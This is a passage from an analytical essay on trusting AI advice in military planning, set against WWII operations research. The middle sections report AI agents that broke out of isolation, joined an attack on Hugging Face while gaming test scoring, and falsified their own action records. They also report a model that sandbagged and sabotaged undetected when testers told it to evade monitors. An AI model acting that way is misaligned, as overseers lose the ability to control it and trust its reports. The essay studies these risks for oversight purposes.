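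Hill and Blair add that a commander who rejects plans he does not understand may lose to an enemy who acts on such plans. They cite a 2024 study of a simulated crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders slowed down to question the AI's logic. The risk of losing this way is the best reason for accepting opaque plans. It would be decisive if those plans were much better than any a staff could check, but nobody has shown that yet.

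Grossman and Goldman argue that a "good enough" model in use gives more advantage than a better one that forces have not yet built into their operations. Similarly, the cleverest plan may not win. When a plan goes wrong, the officers carrying it out have to improvise, which is hard to do well without knowing what each part of the plan was for.

### What an officer could check in 1942

Officers in the war could check the scientists' advice, so they did not have to either obey it blindly or ignore it. Williams's reasoning about depth charges fitted on a few pages and rested on Coastal Command's own attack reports. He recommended changing one setting, and the results came in within months. An AI's campaign plan might have none of these features.

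A long plan can come with a short explanation, but Hill and Blair warn that the explanation may have little to do with how the AI arrived at the plan. They compare it to a parent's story about Santa Claus. This is a serious problem only when people must take the explanation on trust. Blackett's explanation of the convoy figures came after the figures, so it did not describe how he had reached the result either, but this did no harm because officers could test each step against the records. An AI's argument can likewise be useful even if the AI reached its conclusion in some other way, as long as people can check the argument.

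Explanations may also improve how officers handle advice. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the summary of two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who tended to distrust an AI's targeting advice, especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced this distrust and made them weigh the advice more thoughtfully.

Checking the records is a bigger difficulty. Coastal Command's staff could check Williams's count of attacks by counting them again. An AI might combine millions of sensor readings, too many for a staff to check by hand, and Grossman and Goldman point out that an enemy can plant false data among them.

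A campaign plan also changes many things at once, so a good or bad result does not show which parts were sound. Historians still cannot separate the effects of Torpex from those of the 25-foot depth setting, and they could not do so for a plan with forty changes.

Some military AI does give quick feedback. In one system used in Ukraine, a drone's operator picks a target and the software steers the drone onto it, even if the Russians jam the radio link. Engineers can judge the software by counting the hits, without knowing how it recognises the target. *From Reliability to Fit*, a paper published by the US Army War College, argues that soldiers can in principle verify whether a machine has correctly identified an enemy vehicle, and retrain it if it has not, but that this is harder with AI that helps to plan operations.

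### The adviser's aims

Wartime commanders doubted their scientists' judgement, but they had no reason to doubt that the scientists wanted Britain to win. Some advisers had loyalties that might bias them, such as Blackett's to the Admiralty, but officers could at least guess which way an adviser leaned. Commanders who use an AI may not know whether it is pursuing the aim they gave it.

The evidence for this worry comes mainly from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face,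 a company that hosts AI models.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained small falsifications.

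A planning AI could go wrong in a similar way. If engineers train it by rewarding plans that win simulated battles, it may learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation. For example, if the simulation leaves out the time ships need to refuel, the AI's plans might win every test and fail at sea. A commander who judged the AI by its test results would then think it was an excellent adviser.

The incident does not show that a military planner would behave like this. It happened in a hacking test, where the aim was to find a way around obstacles, and the impossible tasks encouraged cheating. But a commander can also set an impossible task without realising it, and he would want the AI to tell him so.

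The investigation also shows how hard it is to check such systems afterwards. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, far more text than they could read. To analyse it, they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious cases and how training produced them, an inquiry nobody needed to make into Williams in 1942.

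A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is one of the few places where people can look for its aims. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitoring systems, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage they had requested without being caught.

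OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to hide. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, the company's monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol. So Astra may well be better behaved than Sol, but it is also harder to catch when it misbehaves. A commander using it would have to rely more on tests of its behaviour and less on reading its reasons.

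AI models' reasoning may become even harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses looped transformers, which run data through the same layers of the network repeatedly. Several safety experts told the magazine they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read the models' reasoning at all.

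### Trusting the adviser or the results

Commanders did not always check the scientists' calculations. HistoryNet writes that by the summer of 1943 the scientists had won the trust of senior American naval officers with "almost oracular feats" against the U-boats. It made some sense to trust a scientist with a good record, because the record was evidence of his skill and judgement. According to Thomas, Blackett and Morse both saw science as a creative activity that relied on these qualities in the individual scientist.

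But Churchill also trusted his adviser, and the adviser was Cherwell. A record can mislead when the next question differs from the earlier ones.

A short record of success is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an AI has given 20 good recommendations and no bad ones, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, since an adviser with that failure rate would have about a one in twenty chance of giving 20 good recommendations in a row. And if the 20 were about scheduling aircraft repairs, they provide little evidence that the AI can plan the invasion of an island.

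Results can also have several causes. The Naval Submarine League counts 193 U-boats sunk in the first 44 months of the war and 100 in the next three, and says operations research was one of many contributions to the change. An admiral who credited the scientists with the whole sevenfold increase in the monthly rate would have trusted their next piece of advice too much.

Hill and Blair suggest checking one AI against others. If several independently developed systems recommend the same plan, the commander acts on it, and if they disagree, people investigate. The idea comes from artillery, where crews fire only when two separate calculations match.

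How much agreement is worth depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of all proposed plans are sound, and that an AI approves 90 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the others. If one AI approves a plan, the chance that it is sound is 82 per cent. If three AIs with unrelated errors approve it, the chance is

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.2³) ≈ 99 per cent

If all three make identical mistakes, it stays at 82 per cent. AI companies train their systems on much of the same text and with similar methods, so the true figure is probably in between. The matching British and American requests for 260 aircraft over the Bay of Biscay probably had the same weakness. The Hugging Face incident adds another risk, because the agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate found a way to cooperate.

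Gunners also know the laws that govern a shell's flight, and they watch where the first shots land. Hill and Blair compare disagreement between AIs to a first shot that misses, but two AIs can disagree without either having observed the target, and both could be wrong.

Where possible, it is better to split a plan into stages that people can test, as Britain did with its radar programme. According to Cortes, fighters in a 1934 exercise intercepted only two in five attacking aircraft. Dowding released £10,000 for radar research only after Robert Watson-Watt had shown that aircraft reflected radio waves. Parliament approved £60,000 for the first five stations after a successful test of working equipment, and the full chain of twenty eventually cost £10 million. The committee could only make recommendations. The RAF tested its procedures in the air at Biggin Hill, where officers who did not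 understand the physics could still see whether a fighter had found its bomber.

The RAF could test radar over England in peacetime, but other plans depend on surprise. An army cannot launch a small part of an invasion as a test, and any wartime trial against the enemy also shows him what is coming.

### Sailing by day

One modern question that Alderson gives for a naval analyst is whether warships should escort merchant ships in a South China Sea conflict. Suppose a navy provides escorts, and its convoys of 30 ships pass through a strait at night because officers believe darkness hides them. A superhuman AI recommends sailing by day. The figures here are invented.

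In the first version, the advice comes with a one-page argument. Enemy submarines find convoys by sound, so darkness does not hide the merchant ships, but it does hide the submarines from patrol aircraft. In the past year, submarines attacked 32 of the 160 convoys that sailed by night and 4 of the 40 that sailed by day, and sank three ships in each attack. The loss rate was 2 per cent by night and 1 per cent by day.

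The commander's staff can pull the logs and recount. They can also ask why some convoys sailed by day, and look at the dates.

| | Night convoys | Attacked | Day convoys | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 40 | 3 | 30 | 2 |
| Autumn | 120 | 29 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 160 | 32 | 40 | 4 |

Most of the day convoys sailed in spring, when the enemy had few submarines. If daylight made no difference, the day convoys should have suffered

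30 × 5/70 + 10 × 31/130 ≈ 4.5 attacks

They suffered four, so the records give almost no reason to prefer daylight. Dyson used the same method to assess Monica. The staff could finish this analysis in an afternoon without risking a ship.

In the second version, the AI gives the order without the argument. Since the order changes only one thing, the staff can still compare day and night losses in their own records, and they may find the same flaw. They would be much worse off with a complete schedule that sent one convoy by day, the next by night with half its escort, and held another in port for four days. They could check that the ships had enough fuel and ask how the AI's earlier schedules had turned out, but they would have no past operation to compare the new schedule with.

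They could also try it, but even a simple trial takes time. Suppose the recount had supported the AI, and daylight really halves a convoy's risk of attack from one in five to one in ten. Each month the navy sends ten convoys by day and ten by night, chosen at random. After one month, there would be about a one in six chance that more day convoys than night convoys had been attacked, and about a one in five chance of a tie. After six months, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that daylight looked worse.

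The enemy is unlikely to wait that long. Walton describes the U-boat war as a series of Allied innovations and German responses, and Dönitz changed his orders two weeks after the April 1943 Bay offensive began. Suppose the enemy can concentrate his submarines and aircraft either at night or by day, with these results.

| | Loss rate of night convoys | Loss rate of day convoys |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy concentrates on nights | 2 per cent | 1 per cent |
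| Enemy concentrates on days | 1 per cent | 3 per cent |

If the navy tried a few day convoys while the enemy still concentrated on the nights, it would find that sailing by day halved the loss rate. If it then sent every convoy by day, the enemy would switch to daytime attacks, and the loss rate would rise to 3 per cent, higher than before the change. The trial would have measured the risk correctly, but only for an enemy who had not yet reacted.

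The navy does better by mixing day and night sailings. If a share d of convoys sail by day, the average loss rate is 2 − d per cent when the enemy concentrates on nights and 1 + 2d per cent when he concentrates on days. When d is one-third, the loss rate is 1.67 per cent whatever the enemy does. The navy should choose one convoy in three at random to sail by day, so that the enemy cannot predict which ones will.

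An officer who receives this argument can check the algebra in a minute and then question the 3 per cent, which is a guess because the enemy has never concentrated on the days. An officer who receives only the schedule sees a few convoys sailing by day for no apparent reason, and cannot tell whether the plan is good or the AI has made a mistake. If he moves those convoys back to the night, the loss rate returns to 2 per cent.

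The AI could print the rule beside the schedule without weakening the plan, because an enemy who learned that one convoy in three sailed by day could not push the loss rate above 1.67 per cent unless he also knew which ones.
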